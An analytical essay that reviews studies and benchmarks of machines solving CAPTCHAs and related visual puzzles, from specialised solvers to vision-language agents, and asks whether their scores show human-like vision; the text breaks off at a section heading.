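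The ranking looks different when the spacing between letters changes. Vicarious made CAPTCHA images with slightly varied gaps between letters and tested a conventional network trained on CAPTCHAs, citing Google's network as an example of the type. The conventional network performed poorly when the spacing changed slightly, while Vicarious' model continued to perform well as the letters spread apart.

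This failure is surprising because wider gaps should make the task easier, since separating the letters had been the hard part ever since the Microsoft experiments. The design of Google's network suggests a likely reason. It has a separate classifier for each character position, and all of them draw on the whole image. The third classifier isn't given the location of the third letter, so it has to learn to find it from examples. If every example has similar spacing, it may learn to rely on where the third letter usually falls. Small changes in spacing then add up along the word. If each gap grows by 3 pixels, the eighth letter moves by 21, in an image only 200 pixels wide.

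The spacing test is better evidence about parity than the headline scores because it can distinguish a solver that recognizes letters wherever they are from one that recognizes them only in their usual places. Both could score 99.8% on fresh images from the same generator, and testing them on a million more wouldn't reveal the difference, but their scores would differ once the spacing changed. A person who reads a word at one spacing can read it at another, so if a machine matches people only at the original spacing, we have no reason to expect it to match them under other conditions.

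A conventional network would probably cope if its training images had varied spacing, so the result shows a limit of what one network had learned, not necessarily of the whole approach. But someone has to anticipate each change and add it to the training set, whereas people cope with unfamiliar spacing without preparation.

Vicarious also chose the test and had an interest in the result. Its model learns letters one at a time, so it should handle changes in spacing well. A rival might have chosen heavy local warp, which Microsoft's network read far better than people did, and Vicarious' model might then have compared less favourably. The company's account gives no human scores for the respaced images, although slightly wider gaps are very unlikely to make them harder for people to read.

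Vicarious's model scored 57% to 67% on four styles of CAPTCHA. Vicarious could raise its score to as much as 90%, about as good as people on reCAPTCHA, by optimizing the model for a single style. Because the gain came from fitting the model more closely to one kind of challenge, the higher score doesn't necessarily mean that the optimized model is closer to human vision.

### Street photographs

By 2024, the usual target was a grid of photographs. For *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2*, Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer (2024) built a solver at ETH Zurich from YOLOv8, a publicly available model that recognizes objects in images. They trained it further on about 14,000 labeled pictures, most from a public collection, to sort each square of a grid into one of 13 classes, such as buses, bridges and hydrants. Its first choice was right 82.4% of the time. It did best on hydrants (100%) and buses (97%) and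 less well on bridges (84%).

The paper's main claim is that the solver beat 100% of the CAPTCHAs. This means that it always got through in the end, as reCAPTCHA can keep offering new challenges until it accepts the visitor. The solver needed 2.71 challenges on average, compared with 3.50 for the one person tested, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.11).

The number of challenges is a poor measure of vision because the service bases it partly on other factors, such as browser history and cookies. Without either, the same solver needed 8.38 challenges on average. The person also mostly got grids that replace each picture after a click, while the solver mostly got the other two kinds. For grids that divide up a single photograph, Plesner and colleagues used a ready-made version of YOLOv8 that could recognize only 9 of the 13 classes. The solver skipped any challenge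 that asked for one of the other four, such as stairs, which would improve a person's results too.

Plesner and colleagues did not test transfer, but the ready-made version offers a little evidence of it. Its makers had trained it on a broad set of objects, and the team did not retrain it on CAPTCHAs. It was still useful on reCAPTCHA's photo grids, so some of what it had learned elsewhere carried over. The paper gives no separate score for those grids, so we can't tell how much.

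The paper also suggests that a good CAPTCHA marks the boundary between the most intelligent machine and the least intelligent human. But a program that can name 13 kinds of object passed this one, so it can't have marked a boundary in general intelligence, or even in vision.

### What the human scores measure

The user study by Searles and colleagues gives the fullest picture of the human side. Together with its follow-up on people who gave up, it covered 1,400 online workers and 14,000 CAPTCHAs. About 70% of the workers lived in the United States, and two-thirds were between 20 and 39. The researchers set their results beside those of bots from other papers:

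| Kind of CAPTCHA | People: seconds | People: accuracy | Bots: seconds | Bots: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA checkbox | 3.1–4.9 | 71–85% | 1.4 | 100% |
| reCAPTCHA pictures | 15–26 | 81% | 17.5 | 85% |
| hCaptcha pictures | 18–32 | 71–81% | 14.9 | 98% |
| Distorted text | 9–15.3 | 50–84% | under 1 | 99.8% |
| Geetest slider | 28–30 | no figure | 5.3 | 96% |
| Arkose puzzles | 18–42 | no figure | no figure | no figure |

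Searles and colleagues concluded that bots can beat people on both speed and accuracy. The bots' lead in accuracy is large for hCaptcha but only about four points for reCAPTCHA's pictures, where the bot's time also falls within the human range. The bots and the people also answered different challenges, often years apart. In the checkbox row, the human "accuracy" matches the share of visitors whom Google let through without a picture, so that row doesn't measure vision.

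The human figures in the text row are rates of agreement, not accuracy. Differences in capitalization lowered them, although people who type "w" for "W" have usually recognized the letter.

Human performance also depended on factors unrelated to the image. Half the participants in the main study believed they were testing an account-creation form, and they took 26.7% longer on average than those who knew the study was about CAPTCHAs. Solving time rose by about 0.09 seconds per year of age, or 4.5 seconds between the ages of 20 and 70. When the follow-up doubled the pay, people were 21.5% faster in the account-creation version and 27.4% slower in the other. The groups also differed in other ways, so we shouldn't read too much into any one of these numbers, but a human baseline clearly varies with who is tested and under what conditions.

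A machine can outscore people by a few points without having better vision, because careless mistakes lower people's scores. Suppose people can read 98% of a set of distorted words when they take care, but get one word in ten wrong because they hurry or mistype. They will score 0.98 × 0.9, or about 88%. A machine that can read only 90% of the words but makes no careless mistakes will outscore them, even though there are five times as many words it can't read. It may still be the better choice for transcribing a million words.

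Researchers can reduce this problem by paying for accuracy, allowing a second look, or taking a majority vote. In the example, if three people read each word and their mistakes are independent, at least two will read it correctly about 96% of the time, and the machine's lead disappears. Voting doesn't help when the image is unreadable, because then everyone fails on the same items. The Microsoft experiments addressed the problem by showing that the same people did very well on easier letters. None of the bot results in the table includes such a control.

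The solver studies support the claim that machines can match or beat human scores on a known distribution of challenges, but this is firm only where people took the same test under reasonable conditions. The studies seldom support broader claims because researchers had little reason to test whether solvers transferred to other challenges. A website shows only its own challenges, so a solver needs to handle only those. Some of the solvers that nobody tested for transfer may have transferred better than Vicarious' spacing test would suggest.

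## General models and agents on many kinds of CAPTCHA

A specialised solver passes a CAPTCHA because its builders designed it for that one kind of challenge. A vision-language model isn't designed for picture grids, so when it passes one, it is using something it learned for other purposes. In that sense, even its first attempt tests whether that learning transfers. *Training AIs to Solve CAPTCHAs* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a research abstract that draws the same contrast between general models, which need no training for the task, and specialised detectors, which recognise only the categories they were trained on.

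A general model's success is hard to interpret because developers rarely publish its training data. CAPTCHA screenshots are common on the web, so a model that finds the bridges in an image grid may have seen many similar grids in training. Researchers can reduce this problem by making new pictures, and even more by inventing new kinds of puzzle. They did both in the benchmarks (fixed sets of test items for comparing models) of 2025 and 2026.

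### Twenty types in May 2025

*Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 225 puzzles of 20 types, modeled on commercial ones. The commercial puzzles aren't public, so human designers drew some of the pictures and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, generated the rest. The team left out distorted text and plain image classification because simple programs already solve those. The set includes jigsaws, sliders, dice to count, and icons to click in a given order.

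Nine models attempted the puzzles as agents, through a harness called Browser Use. People solved 93.3% of the puzzles. OpenAI's o3 did best of the models, at 40%, followed by GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 25% each, and the other six scored between 5% and 20%. The models' scores are rough because an agent attempted only one puzzle of each type per run, so a single puzzle changed the score by five percentage points. o3's 8 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 20% to 60%.

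Models generally passed CAPTCHAs where recognizing something was most of the task and failed those where they had to count, place or drag, a pattern that the averages hide. All nine models solved Select Animal, where the visitor clicks on a named animal, and six could find a matching image. None solved the slider, counted the dice or clicked the icons in order. But o3 solved a rotation puzzle and one that involved adding up darts, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the only model to pass a puzzle that required holding down a button.

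Luo and colleagues also looked at how o3 failed. In a puzzle that requires placing a dot at the end of a path, it had the right plan but kept clicking near the center of the picture. It failed an object-matching puzzle because it relied on image filenames and text in the page's code instead of comparing the pictures. If the filenames had been more informative, o3 would have passed without looking at the pictures, and the benchmark would have recorded a success at visual reasoning.

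The team also asked people and models to count the steps in solving the puzzles, to see whether they solve them in a similar way. For a puzzle with four icons to click in order, a person counted three steps and o3 counted five, because o3 included memorizing the order and checking the page after each click. Luo and colleagues took this as a sign that models overthink. But the counts are weak evidence of how people and models solve the puzzle, because people also have to remember the order and notice whether a click has worked, but do so automatically and leave it out of their description.

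### Twenty-seven new families

Some of the same researchers published *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) within a year. By then Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 solved Select Animal every time, and leading models solved 80% to 90% of Bingo puzzles, in which the visitor swaps two squares of a grid to complete a row. Every model had already managed Select Animal in May 2025, but seven of the nine had failed at Bingo, so models improved quickly on Bingo. Some of that improvement may have come from training on the older puzzles, which had been public for months.

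Liu and colleagues attribute agents' success at Bingo to the puzzle's structure. After an agent has read the grid, it can write the contents out as a table, go through the possible swaps, and click twice. It can check each step before moving on. Only reading the grid needs vision, and the icons are clear.

They then designed 27 new families of puzzles around five weaknesses that earlier research had reported in agents. Many families involve more than one weakness. The table gives the paper's example for each weakness, with the best score any model got on that example.

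| Weakness | Example puzzle | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working out how a scene is laid out | Find the pictures that don't match a reflection | 90% | 20% |
| Combining evidence over time | Pick the clips in which moving dots reveal the same solid shape | 90% | 5% |
| Getting an exact number | Count the holes in a set of shapes | 100% | 0% |
| Keeping intermediate results in mind | Choose the cube that a flat pattern folds into | 100% | 20% |
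| Turning a decision into the right action | Drag pieces into place to complete a jigsaw | 100% | 60% |

Across all 27 families, people solved 98.8% of the puzzles, taking 31 seconds on average. GPT-5.2 did best among the models at 5.9%, followed by Gemini 3 Flash at 3.2%, Claude Opus 4.5 at 3.0%, and three others at about 1%. GPT-5.2 and Claude were so slow or expensive that the team tested them on only 135 of the 519 puzzles, five from each family. GPT-5.2 solved eight of these and Claude solved four. GPT-5.2's attempts cost $3,122, or about $23 per puzzle.

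The new test used item selection, as Gossweiler's rotation CAPTCHA had in 2009. The team tried each candidate family on Gemini 3 Flash and on people, and kept it only if the model solved fewer than 30% of the trial puzzles and people solved more than 90%. This selection guaranteed a wide gap between the model and people, but it doesn't explain the whole gap, because the final scores were far below 30% and models from other companies, not used in the selection, did about as badly. Still, the 5.9% average doesn't measure how good GPT-5.2's vision is in general, because the test included only puzzle families chosen for being hard for a model.

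How the puzzles were selected matters less for the claim of breadth, though. If a system nearly always fails a large set of visual tasks that people find easy, it doesn't match people across the range of such tasks, even if the set was hard to find. Liu and colleagues found such a set for the agents of early 2026. The conclusion could still be weakened if the puzzles aren't easy for people, or if the agents are failing for reasons other than vision, and either might be the case.

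The 98.8% figure comes from people with a computing background, who had no time limit. Eight people without that background scored 85.2% overall. The lowest score was 66.7%, from a participant in their eighties, and two participants between 10 and 20 with a primary-school education each scored 88.9%. One family of puzzles, which asks for matching views of a wire frame, took even the computing group two minutes per puzzle. A website using such slow puzzles might lose many visitors, but participants of every age still did many times better than the best agent.

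The other, more serious doubt is whether agents see what people see. Ten of the families use animated pictures, and in six of those, the shape or text is visible only while it moves against a noisy background. An agent in this harness receives a screenshot at each step. A single still from such a puzzle looks like noise, and a person who saw only the still would fail too. Firestone warned about this kind of unequal condition. An agent could compare several screenshots, but Liu and colleagues report that agents often pressed Submit instead of gathering more evidence.

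Agents also failed on puzzles that required only one look. One agent attended to the right part of a jigsaw but clicked Submit at its sixth step without ever dragging a piece. This doesn't show whether it saw where the pieces belonged.

Liu and colleagues tried three ways of helping the agents, and the results are better evidence of why the agents fail than the headline scores are. Letting Gemini 3 Flash reason for longer raised its score only from 0.6% to 3.2%. Changing the harness around Claude Opus 4.5 also made little difference. It solved none of the 135 puzzles with one harness, two with Browser Use and six with Anthropic's own harness, Claude Cowork. These differences may be partly chance, since Claude had solved four with Browser Use in the main experiment.

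Giving Gemini 3 Flash a written hint for each family about what to look for and what to do doubled its overall score to 6.4%. Almost all of the gain came from Red Dot, where the visitor has to click dots as they appear, within a time limit. Gemini's score there rose from 15% to 100%. Evidently it could already see and click the dots, so its earlier score understated its ability. In the other 26 families, the hints raised some scores and lowered others by about the same amount. That is consistent with a real lack of ability, at least on the puzzles that don't move. On the moving puzzles, the screenshots leave out the motion, and a written hint can't supply it.

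### Familiar types under changed conditions

The 27 families were both unfamiliar and aimed at known weaknesses, so they can't show which property made them hard. In *HLL* ("Humanity's Last Line of Verification"), Song, Su and colleagues (2026) instead kept to familiar types and changed the conditions. They built ten types of puzzle, such as sliders, jigsaws, picture grids and distorted text, and tested eight agents on them. Each type appeared on a clean page and on a cluttered one, with background content and sometimes decoy buttons. Five types also had a harder version, and eight had a version that accepted a right answer only if the record of clicks and drags looked valid as well.

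The table shows the three strongest agents. The "normal" column averages only the five CAPTCHA types that have a harder version, so that the scores before and after each change cover the same types.

| Agent | Ten types: clean page | Ten types: cluttered page | Five types: normal | Five types: harder | Eight types: answer only | Eight types: answer and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0% | 79.2% | 97.8% | 62.0% | 88.0% | 23.8% |
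| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8% | 65.8% | 73.7% | 24.0% | 71.3% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 70.4% | 79.2% | 37.0% | 65.8% | 26.3% |

Claude's 90% on clean pages is the best evidence of breadth among these benchmarks. It solved more than half of the puzzles of every type, with no reported training for these particular puzzles. Specialised solvers would have needed about ten separate programs. The researchers used their own pictures and layouts, so familiarity with the general type of puzzle seems to have been enough.

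Other agents were much more uneven. GPT-5.4 solved 98% of the picture grids but only 25% of the puzzles that require selecting icons in a set order. Even Claude Opus solved only 55.5% of those icon puzzles. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was one of four agents out of eight that read every distorted text, but it never restored a picture whose tiles were out of place. In the failed attempts, Song and colleagues found that weaker agents misread text or pictures, middling ones often picked the right target but clicked or dragged to the wrong place, and the strongest mainly lost track in puzzles that take several moves.

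The researchers who tested Claude didn't test people. Claude scored 90%, and Searles and Nakatsuka's participants scored 81% on reCAPTCHA's pictures, but the puzzles were different, so these scores don't show whether Claude does as well as people.

The missing human scores also make transfer harder to judge, because transfer concerns changes that don't trouble people, and without those scores we can't be sure which changes those are. Clutter around the puzzle probably doesn't trouble people, since they often see CAPTCHAs on busy pages. Claude's score fell by about 11 points when clutter was added. GPT-5.4's average hardly changed, but its slider score rose from 68.5% to 100%. Clutter can't make a slider easier, so scores probably vary a good deal from one batch of puzzles to the next, and changes as small as Claude's are weak evidence that clutter affects performance.

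The harder versions caused drops too large to explain that way. Some, such as a slider with less room for error, would trouble people too, but others probably wouldn't. The normal tile puzzle has one pair of tiles swapped, and the harder version has two. Anyone who can fix one pair can presumably fix two with a little more time, but Claude's score fell from 96.5% to 40%. Both versions use the same kind of tiles, so the drop looks more like trouble with searching through possible swaps and remembering which ones are done than a failure to see.

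The last two columns have little to do with vision. A correct answer could fail because of how the agent moved the pointer, as it could with the behavior scores that websites use. Claude ranked first on answers alone but third when its actions also counted.

### Three general models on reCAPTCHA

Agents that can do Bingo might be expected to find reCAPTCHA easy. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs*, from a firm that works on bot detection, suggests that in 2025's models this depended on the kind of grid:

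| Kind of grid | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine fixed photographs | 56.3% | 47.1% | 22.7% |
| Photographs that change after a click | 13.3% | 21.2% | 2.1% |
| One photograph cut into sixteen | 1.9% | 0.0% | 1.1% |

The solver from ETH Zurich, built on a much smaller model that could recognize 13 kinds of object, eventually got past the same service every time. GPT-5 is unlikely to have been worse at recognizing a bus. Roundtable attributed most of GPT-5's low score to "excessive and obsessive reasoning" between actions, which is a problem with how the agent works through a task rather than with its vision. The near-zero scores in the last row are different because all three models had them. Those grids require more than recognizing that the picture contains a motorcycle.

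That leaves two possible explanations. The models might fail to locate the motorcycle precisely, or they might locate it but fail to express its position as a set of clicks. Tests of agents can't easily separate these, because an agent answers only through its actions. A small Swiss study came closer to separating them by having the models explain their answers as well.

### The Bern study

*Breaking Darknet CAPTCHAs with general purpose LLM* (Fehrensen and Hubler, 2026), a study from Bern University of Applied Sciences, tested general models on puzzles from darknet sites, which people reach through anonymity software. Many visitors to these sites switch off JavaScript, the code that websites use to track them, so the sites can't rely on behavior scores and must tell humans from bots by the puzzle alone. This makes the puzzles unusually well suited to a study of vision. The researchers collected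 ten examples of each of three types and gave them as images to GPT-4o, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two settings of Grok 4.20, one of which reasons at length before answering. They used GPT-4o, then two years old, because newer OpenAI models no longer offered a setting they needed to keep the answers stable.

One type is a rotation puzzle, in which a round piece cut from the middle of a picture has been turned and the visitor has to turn it back until it fits. Fehrensen and Hubler note that Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had earlier evaluated seven leading models in *COGNITION* and found rotation particularly hard for them.

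The Bern results were consistent with this. Each puzzle has eight possible positions, so a blind guess is right 12.5% of the time. GPT-4o and both settings of Grok each solved one of ten puzzles, about what guessing would produce. Gemini solved seven, taking 67 seconds per puzzle. A short script that used decades-old image processing and no AI model solved all ten, taking 0.006 seconds per puzzle.

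The script measures how well the two parts of the picture fit together along the cut. It would do the same for a photograph of a harbor or an abstract pattern, without distinguishing between them. A person solves the puzzle by seeing that a ship's mast should continue upward. The designers may have thought of the puzzle as a test of that kind of understanding, but it can be solved as a geometry problem. So a program that recognizes nothing can get a perfect score on a visual CAPTCHA, even when the pictures contain no accidental flaw and the answers are right for a legitimate reason.

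The models' failures are just as easy to misread. Their written explanations often named the right parts of the picture and which ones should line up. Fehrensen and Hubler therefore suspected that the models could recognize a correct fit but couldn't work out the angle that would produce it. They tested this by showing the models all eight positions as finished pictures and asking them to choose.

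| Model | Right when asked for the angle | Right when choosing a picture |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Grok 4.20, with reasoning | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Gemini's one-point gain on ten puzzles is too small to mean anything, but the other three models together went from 3 correct answers out of 30 to 18, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Removing the supposed obstacle raised the score, as Millière and Rathkopf's test requires before a failure can be blamed on format.

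The new version may also be closer to what people do. A visitor turns the piece until it fits, so they too choose among positions they can see. Few people could look at the scrambled picture once and say that it needs another 225 degrees. The original version asked the models for the angle, which is a harder task than the one the website gives people. Fehrensen and Hubler didn't test people on either version, so we don't know how much harder it is.

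In another type, the screen shows several colored rings, and the visitor has to click inside the only one with a gap. Gemini got all ten right, so the task isn't difficult for all general models. GPT-4o got two right and the two settings of Grok got one each. Their answers missed by about 100 pixels on average, when the limit was 30, but their explanations were often correct. In one case Grok correctly described the open ring as the cyan one low in the middle of the picture, then gave coordinates that were too far off. Help Net Security's *An AI CAPTCHA solver talked itself out of the right answer* reported that the models mostly failed here, but didn't mention Gemini's perfect score.

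Part of the evidence that Grok saw the ring but couldn't report its position is weak. Fehrensen and Hubler gave the models access to a script that finds the open ring, and all of them then scored 100%. The researchers took this as confirmation that the models had been able to identify the ring. But the script returned the coordinates itself and the Grok models passed them on unchanged, so a model that couldn't tell an open ring from a closed one would also have scored 100%.

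The explanations are better evidence, although the paper doesn't count how many were right. Even when they were right, "low in the middle" is only a rough location. A visitor needs a more precise one to place a click, and for people, knowing that precise location is part of seeing the ring. So the models may have had some of what we call seeing (the color, the gap and the general area) without the precise location. It would be a mistake to give that no credit, as the CAPTCHA does, or full credit.

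The insect puzzle is the clearest case of a model scoring badly even though it could recognize the objects. The visitor picks the squares with insects from a 3×3 grid. The insects appear as photographs, realistic illustrations, pixel art and stylized drawings, which would have been hard for a solver trained on photographs. Gemini solved all ten grids, and GPT-4o solved eight, missing two badly distorted insects among the 90 squares. Grok without reasoning solved only one. It usually found the insects but gave the wrong numbers for their squares, and sometimes it named square 10 in a grid of nine. With reasoning on, Grok solved nine of the same ten grids.

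Another result shows how hard a wrong answer can be to interpret. When given the script's answers to the rotation puzzles, GPT-4o and Grok accepted them all and scored ten out of ten, while Gemini rejected some and scored eight. The sites' pictures were cut slightly inaccurately. In one, the best fit was at about 129 degrees, but the site accepts only multiples of 45, so the script proposed 135, the correct answer, and Gemini rejected it. When the researchers offered the exact angle instead, Gemini accepted every answer, so it had apparently noticed the six-degree error. Help Net Security concluded that "its eyes were fine", but accurate vision doesn't explain why Gemini chose 315 degrees instead, half a turn from the correct position.

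### Two reports from September 2026

By the time the benchmarks are published, newer models are available. News about those models often comes as a report of a single striking episode. Schneier (2026), *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, includes two such reports, which seem to contradict each other.

One example came from a document by Anthropic, the developer of Claude. According to a press account that Schneier quotes, one of the company's most powerful models had to pick the shape that didn't match the others. It went over the same images repeatedly, doubting each conclusion, and took so long that the challenge expired. At one point it didn't recognize that the CAPTCHA had opened in a new window. It also suggested that the test might be broken.

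The episode shows that a very capable model can still fail a simple-looking visual test, but not how often or why. Trouble picking the odd shape out could well be a problem of vision, while missing a new window is a problem with using a computer, and running out of time is a problem with speed. To tell these apart, someone would have to give the same images to the model and to some people, without a browser or a time limit.

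The other report was that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model at the time, had solved all 48 levels of *I'm Not a Robot*, a game by Neal Agarwal that parodies CAPTCHAs. Schneier stressed that none of the reports he had read was official. If this one is true, the model can handle a long run of varied puzzles, including some that nobody would put on a real website. But the levels were designed to entertain, so they aren't a sample of tasks that people find easy. Some readers who tried the game after Schneier's post got stuck. One couldn't get past the fourth level because he couldn't work out which squares counted as having a "vegetable", and another had to look up help with tic-tac-toe. There is also plenty of advice about the game online, so an agent that could search the web, or had been trained on text about the game, might not have had to solve every level unaided.

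Neither report gives the number of attempts from which its episode was taken. Suppose a model solves each level of the game 90% of the time, and its attempts are independent. With one try per level, it will clear all 48 in a row only about 0.6% of the time (0.9⁴⁸). With up to three tries per level, it will clear the whole game about 95% of the time. A claim that it "solved all forty-eight" is consistent with either case. The same model would also fail about one attempt in ten, so it would be easy to find a transcript in its records where it repeatedly got stuck on a simple shape.

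## Controlled tests of counting, fine detail and tracing

An agent that fails a CAPTCHA may have seen the answer and clicked in the wrong place. To test vision alone, researchers can give a model one picture and one question, without a browser, and grade its written answer. They can also choose pictures that depend mainly on one skill, such as counting, matching shapes or following a line. Agents had done badly on CAPTCHAs that needed these skills (in May 2025, none of nine agents could count dice), and the controlled tests suggest that clicking was only part of the problem. It is much less clear from these tests how far the models are behind people. In two studies published less than two months apart, GPT-6 Astra scored 82.7% and 27.5% on counting.

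### Simple shapes and children's puzzles

An early test of this kind, BlindTest, uses plain drawings of lines, circles and letters. It comes from *Vision language models are blind*, a 2024 paper by Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues. *Visual Prompt Discovery via Semantic Exploration* (2026) describes tasks such as counting how often two jagged lines cross, naming the letter with a red circle around it, following one colored route through a subway map, and saying whether two circles overlap. The models of 2024 are long out of date. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (2026), by Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, includes BlindTest in a large comparison of newer models, but reports scores only for broader abilities, not for BlindTest itself.

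Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) compared models with children in *Baby Vision*. They picked about 100 example pictures from textbooks for children under 12 and standard tests of visual development, then searched the web for similar ones. Annotators wrote a question for each suitable picture, and two experts had to agree on the answer. The benchmark, BabyVision, has 388 questions of 22 types, including mazes, spot-the-difference pictures, folded paper and stacks of blocks to count.

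Sixteen adults with university degrees answered all 388 questions and got 94.1% right. The best model in January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro, averaged 49.7% over three runs. GPT-5.2 averaged 34.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 14.2%.

To compare the models with children, Chen and colleagues gave 20 of the questions to 20 children in each of four age groups (3, 6, 10 and 12) during a 45-minute class period. Most of the models did worse than the average three-year-old. Only Gemini consistently did better, and it still scored about 20 points below the six-year-olds.

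A model that outscores three-year-olds on this test hasn't necessarily caught up with their vision, and "sees like a five-year-old" would be a poor summary of Gemini's result. The test has 20 questions, so a 20-point difference is four questions, and all the children came from a single school population. A three-year-old may also give a wrong answer because they misunderstood the question or lost interest halfway through the class.

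In one puzzle, tangled lines lead from a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core to three colored trash bins. Gemini described the route of each line in words but jumped to another line at a crossing, so it gave the cup's bin to the apple core and the apple core's bin to the cup. On puzzles that involved counting stacked blocks, some of them hidden behind others, the best model scored 20.5% and the adults scored 100%. The adults did less well on other types, getting 78% of the cube-unfolding puzzles right and 80% of a type called "Find the Same", where the best model scored 26.5%.

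A model may be at a disadvantage if it has to describe a route through a maze in words instead of drawing it. Chen and colleagues therefore gave 280 of the questions to three image-generating models, which could draw on the picture. The best got 18.3% right, and none solved any of the mazes. But these weren't the models that had answered in words, so we can't tell from this experiment whether Gemini could have drawn a path that it couldn't describe.

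BabyVision scores have risen since. *ResVision* (2026), a paper from November, reports three runs of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 got about 55% of the 388 questions right when it answered directly, and 80% to 82% with a method that changes how it resizes and inspects the picture. The adults still scored about 13 points higher. With the same model and questions, the method added about 26 points, whereas Kimi K3 answering directly scored only about 5 points higher than Gemini had in January. A large part of the original gap evidently depended on how a model takes in a picture.

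### Tasks that take more than one look

A person counts the sheep in a field by looking from one to the next and keeping a tally. A model usually receives the whole picture at once, as a fixed sequence of numbers, although it may draw on different parts of the sequence as it reasons. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this amounts to looking again. Its benchmark, ActiveVision, consists of tasks that are very hard to do from a single glance.

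It has 17 tasks in three groups. In the scanning tasks, the model has to find and count things spread across the picture, such as separate fields in an aerial photograph or closed loops in a tangle of rope. In the tracing tasks, it has to follow something such as a chain of arrows or a path through a maze. In the comparison tasks, it looks for exact copies of a shape or differences between two panels.

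A program draws each puzzle with random positions, outlines and curves, and records the correct answer. An image generator then redraws it to look like a photograph, so that tangled loops become ropes lying on driftwood. The random shapes matter because they don't have names. A model can reason from a description like "six red circles in the top left", but no short description captures twenty scattered dots, which have 190 pairwise relations (20 × 19 / 2). A model that reasons only from a summary of such a picture lacks information it needs.

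Zhang and colleagues tested six models on 85 pictures, five for each of 17 tasks. Three people answered the same pictures and averaged 96.1%, with scores from 94.1% to 97.6%, taking about 34 seconds per picture. The best model, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, got nine right (10.6%) and none on 11 of the tasks. Claude Fable 5 got three right (3.5%).

These figures are rough because the test is small. Nine out of 85 is compatible with a true rate of about 6% to 19%, and three out of 85 with about 1% to 10%, so we can't use them to rank the models. Three people are also too few to establish a typical human score, but neither problem comes close to explaining a difference of 85 points.

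More reasoning made little difference. Going from no reasoning to the highest setting raised GPT-5.5's score from 2.4% to 10.6% and multiplied its cost per picture by nearly a hundred. Spending 31 times as much per picture did not improve Fable 5's score. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.5 got two of the 85 questions right whether or not it received the picture.

Zhang and colleagues pooled 18 runs across five models at various reasoning settings and found a typical kind of wrong answer in each group of tasks.

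The models tended to undercount objects, and the share they missed grew with the true number. Zhang and colleagues think the models glimpse the picture without scanning all of it. That may be right, but guessing could produce a similar shortfall in crowded pictures, since a model that always answered with some middling number would also fall further short as the number of objects grew.

When tracing, the models usually went wrong within the first step or two. Three of the tasks ask for an ordered list of what a curve passes, and no model got a complete list right in 270 attempts (15 pictures in each of 18 runs). Occasional slips can't explain this, because a model that took each step correctly 90% of the time would finish the shortest path, which has six steps, 53% of the time (0.9⁶). It looks more as if the models never started following the line.

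In two tasks that ask which numbered parts differ between two panels, the models tended to answer that nothing had changed. At its three highest reasoning settings, GPT-5.5 answered "none" to nearly every question, so it missed every real difference and raised no false alarms. With reasoning off, it caught 27% of the real differences but also flagged 21% of the identical panels. A model answering at random would have about equal rates, so GPT-5.5 could hardly detect the differences in either case, and more reasoning only made it less likely to report one.

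The pictures look like photographs but are synthetic, and we don't know how well the scores predict performance on real photographs. An image generator could also add or lose an object while redrawing a puzzle, making the stored answer wrong. This can't have happened often, since three people working separately agreed with the stored answers about 96% of the time. The choice of tasks limits the conclusion more, because Zhang and colleagues set out to test one suspected weakness. They found it, and GPT-5.5's score of 10.6% measures that weakness rather than its vision as a whole.

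### Models that write their own vision code

A model that can't count regions by looking might write a program to count them. Zhang and colleagues tested this with three coding agents. Each agent got a picture, a question, and an isolated computer where it could write and run code and look at the resulting images.

| System | Right without tools | Right with its own code | Minutes per picture with code |
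|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 10.6% | 37.6% | 12.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.4% | 24.7% | 14.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.5% | 50.6% | 13.9 |

Fable 5 got three answers right without tools and 43 with them, so its score without tools badly understated its ability to do this sort of work. Even with tools, it failed half the time, took about 25 times as long as a person and cost $7.63 per picture.

Code helped most on tasks that reduce to measurement, such as comparing two outlines, where a program can cut both out and check whether they match. The three agents got between 43% and 66% of the comparison tasks right. On the tracing tasks, GPT-5.5 got 1 of 25 pictures right, Opus 4.8 got 3 and Fable 5 got 10. None of the agents ever counted the tangled loops correctly.

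In one of its failures, GPT-5.5 used the right formula but miscounted the objects in the image. The task was to count the enclosed regions in a network of beads joined by strands. For a connected network without crossings, the number of regions is the number of strands minus the number of beads, plus one. GPT-5.5 wrote a program to find the beads and strands by color, but because of the background texture, the program found 56 beads instead of 68 and 67 strands instead of 77. This gave 67 − 56 + 1 = 12 regions instead of the correct 77 − 68 + 1 = 10.

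One of the Claude agents made a different kind of mistake on a hedge maze. Its program classified a shadowed piece of hedge as a path and drew a route through it. The agent then looked at the drawing and said that the route never crossed a hedge. Most people would have caught the error at a glance. A model can use code for some of the work of analyzing an image, but it still has to see well enough to check the result.

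When the programs did work, they raised the score by a method unlike a person's, much as the short script in the Bern study had solved rotation puzzles without recognizing anything in them. A system's score with tools therefore doesn't show whether it sees as people do. That score matters more to a website trying to keep bots out, although 14 minutes per challenge would be too slow for most bots.

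Simpler kinds of help can work too. Children often point at things as they count them, and *Give the Model a Finger* (2026) tested whether something similar would help two smaller models. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite counted correctly in 25.2% of pictures when it answered directly, 41.3% when it had to list each object's position, and up to 45.5% when it could mark the picture. So most of the gain came from making it go through the objects one at a time. Qwen3-VL-32B improved only from 32.2% to 35.7% at best.

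### GPT-6 Astra on 55 benchmarks

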